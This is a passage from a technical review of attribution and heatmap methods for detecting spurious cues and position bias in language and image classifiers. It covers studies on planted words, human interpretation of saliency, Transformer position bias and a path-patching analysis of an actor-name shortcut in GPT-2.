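The methods located the tag but not the blur. For images without the tag, the two models' heatmaps had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 under three of the four methods, so they did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown cue. This seems right for a developer who has only one model and so can't compare heatmaps. But these similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how much the heatmaps of two normal models differ.

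The false alarms are more worrying. Another version of this test compared the normal model's heatmap with one that marks only the cue. For dog photos with a tag, the structural similarity was between 0.73 and 0.81, although this model didn't use the tag. With plain gradients, the normal model's heatmaps matched the tag better (0.76) than those of the model that relied on it (0.71). Structural similarity also counts agreement on blank areas, which may inflate these figures. Even so, a developer who sees a highlighted tag can't conclude that the model uses it without also adding or removing the tag and checking whether the prediction changes.

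Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and didn't tell the other. These are the medians:

| What participants saw | Not told: normal model | Not told: relies on cue | Told: normal model | Told: relies on cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
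| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how sensitive a class's output is to a concept that the user defines with example images. Participants clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had both the warning and the TCAV scores. Heatmaps raised some doubt, lowering the faulty model's median rating in both groups from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale.

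### Why it helps to know the cue

To discover the hospital tag from heatmaps, a developer has to inspect an image that contains it, ask for an explanation of the class that goes with it, and realise that the highlighted tag is a bad reason for the prediction. Someone who already suspects the tag can easily arrange the first two steps, but anyone else has to rely on chance. For example, if 2% of reviews contain a rating, a developer who reads heatmaps for 50 randomly chosen reviews has a 36% chance of seeing no ratings (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

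This argument also applies to text, because a heatmap can only mark what is in the input, whether pixels or tokens. The similarity figures depend on the image models and the method of comparing pictures, so they don't carry over to text. Heatmaps probably fail on cues such as word overlap or writing style, as they did on blur, because no single token expresses these cues.

Recognising a bad reason may be even harder in text than in images. A hospital's tag obviously isn't part of a hand, but "4/10" looks like a sensible reason to call a review negative. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) asked four machine learning developers to judge rules that their method, DISCO, had found in text classifiers, such as "in its" → positive. DISCO looks for phrases that keep producing the same label in neutral contexts, without using attribution scores. The developers agreed completely about which rules were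 wrong reasons on a reading-comprehension dataset. For an LSTM trained on film-review sentences, their agreement was slightly below chance (a kappa of −0.041), partly because its rules were as short as "n't" → negative. So even experts who see a suspicious token by itself may not agree that it is spurious.

### Nine students and planted words

The most direct test with text is small. Pezeshkpour and colleagues recruited nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning, and trained models on film reviews with three types of planted cue:

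- Adjectives: positive reviews contained one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious", before a noun phrase.
- First names: one of six common names, such as "Jacob" or "Emma", replaced the names in positive reviews.
- Pronouns: male pronouns appeared only in positive reviews and female ones only in negative reviews.

Each student did three tasks, each with a different cue and a different type of explanation. For each task, the student saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified and tried to identify the cue. Students could also write their own inputs and see what the model predicted.

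| Explanation | Artifacts correctly identified | Queries to the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential examples with highlighted tokens (the combined method) | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw only influential examples mostly gave up early. The gap between the other two rows could easily be due to chance, given nine students and random pairings of cues and explanations. The scores' contribution is also unclear, because no group could query the model without seeing an explanation.

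The students had an easier task than a developer would, because they knew that there was a cue and that it consisted of words, and they saw only reviews where the model had failed. Using integrated gradients, they still missed about two thirds of the artifacts. Averaging each token's gradient, which works badly with BERT, may have made these attribution scores worse.

Newer tools for language models let users query the model. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) presents a system in which users view the scores for a prompt, edit the prompt and immediately see the new response. The paper describes attribution scores as useful hints about where to look, though most of them don't causally predict behaviour. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) adds an explanation of the heatmap written by a second language model. This may make the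 scores easier to read, but the reader still has to decide whether the highlighted token is a bad reason for the prediction.

### How people read highlighted words

People may also misread the scores. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, showed crowd workers 150 Wikipedia sentences with words coloured to indicate importance. They asked the workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The colours came from random numbers for 64 workers and from SHAP scores for the other 36.

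The colour of a word had by far the clearest effect on its rating, but the colours of its neighbours also affected it. With random scores, a strongly coloured neighbour made an unrelated word seem less important. If the two words formed a phrase, as in "New York", a strongly coloured left neighbour could make the second word seem more important. With SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the right neighbour instead.

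Jacovi and colleagues also confirmed earlier findings that a word's length and capitalization affect how people rate it. They call their study only a proof that such effects exist. It suggests that readers could underestimate a short cue such as "!" beside strongly coloured words, but it didn't test whether people find cues. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, 2022) found that bar charts, or colours adjusted for people's biases, can reduce some of these distortions.

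### Pooling scores and choosing inputs

Developers can combine the scores from a whole dataset, as Ebert and colleagues do, which can expose a cue even if it occurs in few texts. This is easier for text than for images because the same token recurs in many inputs.

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried this with BERT classifiers in three steps:

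1. Average each word's attention score over the dataset, with a penalty for rare words, which can otherwise come top by accident.
2. Compare the result with a second dataset for the same task, and favour words that matter only in the first.
3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms, and keep the words for which this changes accuracy the most.

Crowd workers then judged whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. If a word did not, it counted as a shortcut.

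| Dataset | Pooling only | With a second dataset | With synonyms too |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

For film reviews, pooling alone produced almost only genuine sentiment words, such as "terrific" and "impeccable". A good classifier should rely on such words, so a spurious cue reaches the top of the list only if it outscores many of them. In the kitchen reviews, the top words included brand names such as "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart". Wang and colleagues tried integrated gradients instead of attention on two datasets and got similar results.

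The workers judged only whether a word looked like a bad reason for the prediction, not whether the model relied on it. In kitchen reviews that contained confirmed shortcuts, masking those words changed accuracy only from 99.15% to 99.21%. Either the model hardly used these words or the rest of the review was usually enough for a correct prediction.

A test on short biographies is more convincing. The classifier had to tell surgeons from physicians, and the data contained few female surgeons or male physicians, so gender was a strong cue. Six of the top ten words, including "she" and "mrs.", were gendered, and the top 50 included nine of the twelve gendered words on a list made in advance. A developer reading the top words would probably notice the pattern.

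Pooling can't remove a bias in the attribution method, because the bias recurs in every text. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that attribution methods for text systematically favour certain words or positions. A word could therefore top the pooled list even though the model hardly uses it, much like the false alarms with tags. Computing attribution scores for the same texts with a model trained on data without the suspected cue would help detect this.

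Developers can also choose which heatmaps to read. Ribeiro and colleagues select texts whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible. They asked crowd workers to compare the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers with one trained on cleaned data. The second classifier did worse on newsgroup posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but better on websites about the same topics (69.0% against 57.3%). After seeing six explained posts, most workers correctly chose the second classifier, and they did better with the selected posts than with random ones. But the workers had two models to compare, which makes a strange explanation easier to notice.

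Choosing inputs that the model gets wrong should also help, since a spurious cue is a likely cause of mistakes. But if the validation data contain the same cue as the training data, relying on it will cause few mistakes there. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a good validation set the biggest caveat to their approach.

### Searching without a heatmap

Recent work automates more of the search. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attribution scores to choose which tokens to alter, then checks whether the model's output changes as it should. The failures it found included over-reliance on named entities and topical keywords.

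*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for cues without using attribution scores. Ravuru and Srivastava object that comparing datasets, as Wang and colleagues do, only works if one of them lacks the cue, which is unlikely when crowd workers wrote both under similar instructions. In their method, a language model reads training examples without labels and proposes patterns as short programs that return true or false, which can also describe relations such as word overlap. The method keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. A language model then edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, and the classifier's probability for the label has to fall.

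Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model propose patterns that a classifier might rely on, so a person doesn't have to notice a strange token, and then test whether the classifier relies on them. For inference on MultiNLI, their method confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, including word overlap and negation. For sentiment, it found no patterns that the classifiers relied on. The method can't confirm a shortcut that the language model doesn't propose.

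## Reliance on position, in models and in the methods

A model can learn a shortcut based on position rather than on particular words. For example, if the answers in the training data are mostly near the start of a passage, the model can learn to pick answers from there. High attribution scores near the start could be a sign of this, but some methods tend to give high scores to certain positions whatever the model has learned.

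### Models that learn where the answer is

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, tested this with the Wikipedia questions in SQuAD. In about a third of its training questions, the answer is in the first sentence. They trained three models on only those questions and compared them with models trained on the same number of random questions. BiDAF is a recurrent network, and XLNet is a Transformer that encodes relative positions. These are the F1 scores on ordinary test questions:

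| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| Answer always in the first sentence | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| Same questions, sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |
| Same questions, only the first sentence kept | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |

BERT trained on examples whose answer was in the first sentence still scored 85.81 when the test answer was there too, but only 12.12 when it was elsewhere. Shuffling the sentences during training recovered most of the lost performance, so the choice of questions wasn't the main problem.

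Cutting each passage down to its first sentence worked almost as well for BERT, even though every answer was still near the start. With only one sentence left, sentence position no longer helped distinguish the answer from other text, so training rewarded the model much less for using position. The bias also arises only when the answer positions in the training data are strongly skewed. BERT trained on all of SQuAD did about equally well on answers in the first sentence (88.68) and elsewhere (88.61).

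Ko and colleagues diagnosed the problem by retraining and by examining BERT's internal vectors. They measured the cosine similarity between each word's embedding and the final vector at that word's position. In the biased model, this similarity was high for the first few tokens and then fell, and the output logits followed it more closely than in the normal model. They didn't use attribution scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether such scores would have revealed the shortcut. It would be a good test of them, since the researchers know what the biased model relies on.

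Their best remedy combines the model's probabilities p with a fixed score b for each position during training:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g · log b).

They set log b to 1 in the first sentence and 0 elsewhere. With g = 1, BERT's F1 score rose only to 42.24, but it rose to 81.64 when the model learned g for each example, with an average of 7.42. The size of g probably explains the difference. A value of 1 makes a position in the first sentence only e ≈ 2.7 times as likely relative to others, and a value of 7.42 about 1,700 times. With the larger value, the fixed term can account for the position of the answers almost by itself, which leaves p, the only part the model uses at test time, to be learned from the words.

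Position can also matter when a model labels every word. Ben Amor, Granitzer and Mitrovic (2023), in *Impact of Position Bias on Language Models in Token Classification*, studied CoNLL03, a news dataset in which models label names as people, places or organizations. More than half of the people's names in its training data are among the first five words. To move words without changing their neighbours, they repeated each test sentence up to ten times in a row and scored each copy separately.

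| Model | Position encoding | F1, original sentence | F1, tenth copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Absolute | 90.66 | 88.35 |
| BERT variant | Relative | 90.47 | 85.53 |
| RoFormer | Rotary | 85.34 | 81.38 |
| BLOOM | Penalty for distance (ALiBi) | 75.15 | 68.8 |
| GPT-2 | Absolute | 79.16 | 43.3 |

None of the encodings prevented the decline. But an input of ten copies is also far longer than most training sentences, 80% of which have at most 25 words, and few real texts repeat a sentence ten times. GPT-2's figure is especially hard to interpret because it varied by 11 points between training runs.

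As one remedy, Ben Amor and colleagues shifted the position numbers of each training sentence by a random amount, without changing its length. This raised BERT's score on the tenth copy to 89.64, so the position numbers themselves seem to cause part of the decline. The other remedy, joining training sentences in random orders, raised the score to 90.0. Neither remedy helped on a larger dataset, OntoNotes 5.0.

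### What a peak at the start can mean

Suppose that the attribution scores for many film reviews peak on the first few words. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model prefers that place.
- Useful words tend to stand there, for instance because reviewers open with their verdict.
- The attribution method favours that place.

A developer can test these explanations by moving the same text. Take the review "The acting is superb. The plot is dull." and swap its sentences. If only one explanation is true, the results should look like this:

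| Explanation | Peak after the swap | Predicted label after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers the start | Stays at the start | Changes |
| The words at the start were useful | Moves with the words | Stays the same |
| The method favours the start | Stays at the start | Stays the same |

The scores can therefore show whether the peak follows the words. If the peak stays at the start, only the model's output can show whether the position bias comes from the model or the method. The two sentences have to disagree, because otherwise the label would probably stay the same in all three cases. In longer texts, swapping sentences can also change the meaning, for example by separating "it" from the noun it refers to.

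Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, ran a controlled version of this test on small networks. Each input contained eight items, each followed by a label, and then a final item for the network to label. They put the same item in two places but gave only one of them the right label, and compared accuracy when the right label came earlier with accuracy when it came later. The two inputs differ only in where the right label is, so any gap in accuracy comes from position.

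Networks with a causal mask, which blocks attention to later positions as in decoders, generally did better when the correct label came first, even though the training data favoured no position. The gap grew with the number of layers. This position bias therefore came from the networks' design, not from a spurious cue in the data.

### Scoring a position apart from its word

BERT adds a position vector to each token embedding. The gradient norm can't give the two different scores, because the output depends only on their sum and so has the same gradient with respect to each.

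Gradient times input does give different numbers, ∇f·e for the token embedding e and ∇f·p for the position vector p. But with BERT these numbers are misleading. As shown above, layer normalization makes the total score of e, p and the segment embedding s almost zero. Therefore

∇f·p + ∇f·s ≈ −∇f·e.

Whenever the word gets a positive score, the normalization alone gives its position and segment together an equally large negative one. A developer might mistake this for evidence that the position counts against the prediction.

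*Revisiting LRP* applies LRP's linear rule to the sum of the word vector e and the position vector p. If a component of e + p has relevance R, the position receives R · p/(e + p + ε). For example, if the word contributes 0.6, the position contributes 0.2 and the relevance is 0.4, the position receives 0.1.

Rotary encoding, which Llama and Qwen models use, has no position vector to score. In each attention layer, the model instead rotates the queries and keys by an angle that grows with their position. The attention logit between places i and j becomes

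qᵢᵀ R(i − j) kⱼ,

apart from a constant factor, where the rotation R depends only on the distance between the two places. *Revisiting LRP* treats the rotation at each place as an additional input. It gives this rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key, then adds up the positive parts over all layers.

These position scores did about as well as AttnLRP in tests that remove or add tokens in order of their scores. For Llama 2 on film reviews, one measure from these tests (higher is better) was 0.771 for position scores alone, 0.779 for AttnLRP and 0.796 for the two combined. For Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, the figures were 0.374, 0.365 and 0.377.

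The "position" scores also contain information about words, which may be why they do so well. The relevance of a rotation comes from the query and key that it rotates, and these depend on the words. A word whose key matches a query well can pass high relevance to its rotation regardless of the word's position. The scores therefore don't show that position matters to these models as much as words do.

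Position information also comes from sources other than the rotations. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) explains that rotary attention logits depend on relative distance, but the causal mask reveals absolute position because the first token can attend only to itself, the second to two positions, and so on. The vectors passed from one layer to the next also carry some absolute-position information. Scores for the rotations alone could miss both sources.

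### Attribution when there is nothing to learn

One way to look for position bias in attribution methods is to remove any reason for a model to prefer a place. Kamp, Bakker and Blok did this in *Explanation Bias is a Product* with three artificial datasets. Every text had 20 tokens in random order and a random label:

- some mixture of "table", "the" and full stops;
- some mixture of full stops and commas;
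- punctuation marks that each occur only once.

They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model with rotary encoding, on 8,000 texts per dataset, using ten random seeds for each model. As expected, the models did no better than chance on new texts. They then computed six kinds of attribution scores for 1,000 test texts and recorded the position of the top-scored token in each. Without position bias, each of the 20 positions should hold the top-scored token in about 5% of the texts.

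They measured the difference between the observed distribution P and this uniform distribution U by the Jensen-Shannon distance. With M = (P + U)/2, the usual formula is

JS(P, U) = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ U log₂(U/M)].

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If the first token gets the top score in half of the texts, and the top scores in the other half are spread evenly over the remaining 19 positions, the two sums are 0.163 and 0.247, so the distance is √0.205 ≈ 0.45. If the first token got the top score in every text, the distance would be 0.92.

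The table gives the distances for BERT and ModernBERT, in that order:

| Method | "table", "the", full stops | Full stops and commas | Unique punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied by the input | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.09 |
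| LIME | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP (hides tokens in groups) | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.10 |

The plain gradient had the largest distance in five of the six columns. With ModernBERT on full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the first token. If it favoured no other position, a distance of 0.66 would mean that the first token ranked highest in about three quarters of the texts. This is worrying because the gradient norm was the best method for finding planted words in BERT. However, Kamp, Bakker and Blok used the default settings of a software package, so the result may not hold for every way of reducing a gradient to one number.

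Bias towards particular tokens showed the opposite pattern. Averaged over the methods, the token distance was lower for BERT (0.05, 0.04 and 0.19 on the three datasets) than for ModernBERT (0.15, 0.06 and 0.29). On unique punctuation, the gradient method with ModernBERT had almost no position bias (0.05) but a strong bias towards certain marks (0.56). Position and token distances aren't directly comparable, though, because the highest possible distance depends on the number of options. It is 0.56 when there are only two kinds of token.

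### Does the bias belong to the method?

Kamp, Bakker and Blok attribute the bias mainly to the methods. They reason that if the model were the only source, every method would show the same bias for the same model. But for ModernBERT on full stops and commas, the distance was 0.66 for the gradient and 0.07 for LIME.

This shows that the choice of method matters, but not that the gradient is wrong. Even if a model has learned nothing useful, its output still depends on its input. The output might change more after a tiny change to the first embedding than after one elsewhere, but change about equally whichever token is hidden. The gradient and LIME could then both be right about what they measure.

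The results also varied between models that differed only in the seed. The average distance between their position distributions was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, more than random sampling would produce. A fixed preference in the method can't explain this variation, so part of the bias probably comes from the trained models. Replacing tokens at different positions and comparing the changes in output would help to test this.

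Deletion tests didn't detect the bias. On unique punctuation, every method's comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01, and its sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00. By these measures, the gradient looked as faithful as the others. Deleting or keeping one token hardly changes the output of a model with no useful rule, so the measures don't separate good scores from bad ones here.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok suggest that values near zero could instead be used to check that a model hasn't exploited an artifact. This seems unsafe, because both measures were 0.01 for the second invented classifier above, even though it relied on ratings.

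### Causal sentences in every order

The same researchers then used a task that the models could learn, deciding whether a text describes a cause and its effect. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal. The researchers put every set of three in all six orders, so each sentence appeared twice in each position. If the highest attribution score always went to the same words, it would fall in each position a third of the time.

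BERT's top scores fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially for non-causal texts. For ModernBERT, the distances were only 0.01–0.03 for non-causal texts, but ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with Partition SHAP for causal ones. A distance of 0.11 would arise, for example, if one place got the top score in 46% of texts and the other two in 27% each. This bias is much weaker than the gradient's bias on random tokens, perhaps because the models now had real evidence to use.

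Each sentence appears in each position equally often, so differences in wording can't explain the differences in attribution between positions. But the design can't separate the model's effect from the attribution method's, because all three sentences support the same label and the prediction should be the same in any order. Placing one causal sentence at different positions among two non-causal ones would show whether the model itself gives more weight to the end.

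Methods may also give a high score to a neighbour of the important token instead of the token itself. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, compared six methods on inference pairs, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For three of the methods, about 10% of the tokens ranked in the top four were punctuation. The researchers think the model is very unlikely to use punctuation as a shortcut, since nearly every sentence ends with a full stop. They suggest these methods find roughly where the evidence is but not the exact word. The six methods also agreed more often about phrases than about single tokens, which fits this idea.

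A full stop can be informative. Long hypotheses in SNLI tend to be neutral, and the position of the last full stop indicates how long the hypothesis is. A high score on it could be an error or a sign that the model uses sentence length. Adding a few words that don't change the correct label would help to tell which.

### Position bias before any training

A decoder can give some positions more influence than others before any training. Suppose a decoder has two attention layers and three input tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After the first layer, the first vector contains only the first token, the second contains half of each of the first two tokens, and the third contains a third of each token. The second layer averages these three vectors to produce the final vector at the last position. The shares of the three tokens in that vector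 are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, so the first token has the most influence.

Real Transformers also have residual connections. If a layer's input and its attention output each get half the weight, the shares become 32%, 24% and 44%, a U-shaped profile with the least influence in the middle.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived how a token's influence depends on its position in long texts and models with many layers. With attention alone, the influence of a token at fraction x of the text after H layers is proportional to (ln(1/x))^(H−1)/(H−1)!, which grows without limit towards the start. Residual connections add a separate peak at the last token, which makes the curve U-shaped. Measured gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model had almost exactly the predicted shape, with or without rotary encoding. The U shape remained after ordinary pretraining, but the gradients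 also had sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

A gradient peak at the start or end of a prompt can therefore come from a position bias that the model's training data didn't cause, rather than from a learned shortcut. The gradient is still correct, because small changes at that position do affect the output more.

Other parts of the design can change the shape. Wu and colleagues analysed models that lower attention logits by m for every token of distance. Without residual connections, the combined influence after t layers peaks about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.5, the peak is about 37 tokens back after 24 layers and 74 after 48, so adding layers moves it towards the start of the input. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) adds that neither causal masking nor residual connections is enough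 on its own to force a U shape.

The training data also matters. In Wu and colleagues' small networks, accuracy was U-shaped when the training data favoured both ends and the network had position encodings, but not when the data favoured no position. This is compatible with Chowdhury's result, because Chowdhury measured gradients, and a model doesn't necessarily retrieve information more accurately from positions that have more influence on its output.

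### Predicting token influence from the architecture

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model's architecture predicts the influence of each token position, using ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text. Their calculation resembles the three-token example, but they measured how much attention changes the vectors in each layer instead of assuming equal weights.

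For models that penalize distance, setting the content part of the attention logits to zero removes all influence of the words. This doesn't work for rotary models, because the rotation acts on the queries and keys and would disappear with them. For rotary models, each position's contribution was instead averaged over many texts.

They compared the predictions with gradient norms, also averaged over many texts. They measured the difference with the normalized Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

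| Assumption about residual connections | Average distance to measured influence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Half the weight in every layer | 0.60 |
| Weight measured in each layer | 0.09 |

Their next experiment bears on whether the profiles come from the attribution method. They replaced each token's embedding with zeros in turn and measured the change in the output logit. These profiles differed from the gradient profiles by only 0.06 on average. Since two quite different measures of influence agree on which positions matter, it is unlikely that the gradient alone produces the pattern.

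They also strengthened or weakened attention by 20% in six models. The theory predicted the direction of the change at both ends of the text in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. This is stronger evidence than a matching curve, because they made the predictions without using the altered models' influence profiles.

These results are averages over many texts. In a single text, a word such as "not" near the middle may still matter more than anything at the start. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open how the profile relates to models' difficulty with information in the middle of long prompts.

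### Profiles that survive scrambling

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, examined how the preference changes from layer to layer. They moved a ten-word window through a text one word at a time, so that the same words passed through all ten positions. In each window, they scored every position's contribution to the next-token prediction using layer conductance, a version of integrated gradients for internal vectors, and then averaged the scores for each position.

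The experiment used GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3, with eight texts and a version of one of them with its words in random order. For each layer, the profiles of score by position had correlations above 0.99 between texts, and scrambling the words made little difference. In early layers, the last two positions received about 30–40% of the total score, compared with 20% if all positions counted equally. Their share rose with depth until the last position received nearly all of the score. The preference for the first words was weaker and mostly faded after the early layers.

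Scrambling is good evidence that useful words at certain places don't cause the pattern. Rahimi and colleagues also take the stable profiles as evidence that the pattern isn't specific to their method, but a method that always favoured the end would give stable profiles too. The agreement between gradients and blanked-out tokens in Herasimchyk and colleagues' experiment is better evidence.

A decoder computes the next token from the final vector at the last position, so all the attribution in the last layer has to go to that position. This concentration isn't a preference in the usual sense. The final vector may contain information from any earlier word, so scores at the input are more useful than scores in late layers for a developer who wants to know which words mattered.

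In most layers, the preference for the end was stronger for function words such as "the" and "of" than for nouns and verbs, and the preference for the start was weaker. Subtracting one average profile from the scores of all words would therefore overcorrect some words and undercorrect others.

Comparing two models may work better. A developer looking for a position shortcut like the one in Ko and colleagues' experiment could train a second model on the same data with the sentences shuffled, then compute scores for the same texts with both models. Because the architecture and attribution method are the same, a higher peak at the first sentence in the original model would suggest that it learned to favor that position from the data. Moving the answer to a later sentence would test this directly.

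## Actors' names in film reviews

Bastings and colleagues planted meaningless tokens that determined the label regardless of the rest of the text. A real spurious cue is more likely to be an ordinary word that appears in a few training texts, where the other evidence supports the same label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted an actor's name as a cue of this kind. They then traced how the model used the name and based an attribution method on their findings.

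Names are a realistic choice of spurious cue. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports a test that put different people's names into the same sentences. The gap between a sentence's highest and lowest sentiment scores averaged 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the collection of texts.

### A name in 72 reviews

The dataset, ActorCorr, is a modified version of the IMDB reviews. Eshuijs and colleagues used software to find actors' names and made each one replaceable with another name of the same gender. They cut each review to a two-sentence window. Then they arbitrarily picked two actors and put the name of one, labelled "Good", into a few positive training reviews and the name of the other, labelled "Bad", into a few negative ones. In the main experiments, the planted names appeared in 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3%.

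The classifier was GPT-2, a decoder that OpenAI released in 2019. The prompt contained the review and two options, "A" for negative and "B" for positive, and the prediction was the letter with the higher logit at the last position.

For the test, each of about 10,000 reviews came in three versions that differed only in the name. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over four trained models:

| Reviews | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
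|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the name contradicted the review, accuracy fell by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 on negative ones, an average of 33 points. The name wasn't necessary during training, because the planted reviews also contained other evidence of sentiment. But a two-sentence review contains little evidence, and the model classified only 77% of reviews correctly with their original names. The name would probably matter less in a full review.

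The loss grew quickly as the cue became more common. It was already substantial when 0.1% of the training reviews (about 25) contained a planted name. At 1%, the model misclassified every review in which the name contradicted the text.

A cue this rare is hard to find with the methods described earlier. It barely affects ordinary test accuracy, and Wang and colleagues penalize rare words when pooling scores, which could keep the name off their list.

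### Tracing the name through the model

Comparing versions of a review that differ only in the name shows that the name causes the change in the prediction. To find out which parts of the model carry the effect, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, which combines activations from two inputs:

1. Run the model on a review with the Bad actor and record the logit difference between "A" and "B".
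2. Replace the actor with a random name of the same gender and the same number of tokens. Run the model on this altered review and store the output, or activation, of every component.
3. Run the model on the first review again, but swap in one component's stored activation. Let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the final output.
4. Measure how much the logit difference has changed.

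The names need the same number of tokens so that all positions match. If the logit difference favours "negative" by 2.0 with the Bad actor, and by 0.8 after swapping one attention head's activation, that head accounts for 1.2 of the difference through the chosen path.

Eshuijs and colleagues repeated this for every attention head and feed-forward layer, using 200 positive reviews. When only the direct path to the output was open, a few late attention heads had most of the effect, and head 2 in layer 11 (head 11.2) had the largest. None of the feed-forward layers had much direct effect. Head 11.2 also attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output favoured a label more strongly when the planted name was present.

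Eshuijs and colleagues called these the Label Heads and patched again, letting each change reach the output only through the Label Heads' input. The first feed-forward layer had the largest effect, and several later ones also contributed. They propose that the feed-forward layers add features to the vector at the name's position and that, at the last position, the Label Heads turn these features into evidence for a label. The patching results support this route, but the idea that early layers retrieve facts about a name comes mainly from earlier research on other tasks.

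They also describe the model as deciding before it has processed the whole review. This is true of the vector at the name's position, which in a decoder can't include information from later words. But the Label Heads act at the last position, where evidence from the rest of the review is also available, so the name alone doesn't determine the prediction.

As a check on the proposed circuit, they ran the test reviews with random names but swapped in the Bad actor's activations along the path from the first feed-forward layer to the Label Heads and from there to the output:

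| Reviews | Random name | Random name, circuit swapped in | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 72.1% | 63.5% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 83.6% | 88.8% |

The circuit reproduced 57% of the Bad actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. This is a large share for so few components, but the rest comes from other paths.

### From attention heads to token scores

Head-based Token Attribution, or HTA, uses the same idea to score tokens without a second input. It first selects the attention heads whose output at the last position favours one label by more than a threshold τ. It then computes, for the token at place i,

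HTAᵢ = Σ Aᵢ · LD(xᵢW),

where the sum runs over the selected heads. The parts of the formula are:

- Aᵢ is the attention weight that the head puts on place i from the last position.
- xᵢ is the vector at place i as it enters the head's layer.
- W combines the head's value and output matrices, so xᵢW is what the head would add at the last position if it attended only to place i.
- LD(z) = z · (u_A − u_B), where u_A and u_B are the vectors that the model uses to compute the logits of "A" and "B". It measures how far z favours one label over the other.

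For example, a head might put 0.5 of its attention on the text's first token and 0.3 on an actor's name. If LD(xᵢW) is 0.1 for the first token and 5 for the name, their scores are 0.05 and 1.5. Attention alone would rank the first token higher. HTA therefore avoids two of the problems with raw attention weights. Its scores have a sign, and tokens that attract attention without carrying evidence for a label score low.

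Each selected head's scores add up to that head's direct effect on the logit difference, apart from constants and normalization, which the formula leaves out. HTA ignores the direct effects of feed-forward layers and of heads below the threshold, so the scores don't add up to the model's whole logit difference. HTA could therefore miss a cue that the model uses mainly through those components.

A more basic problem is that by a late layer, xᵢ contains information from earlier tokens as well as from token i. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that when a model takes the whole sentence into account, its conclusion may be stored at the final full stop. HTA would then give the full stop a high score, even though the evidence came from earlier tokens.

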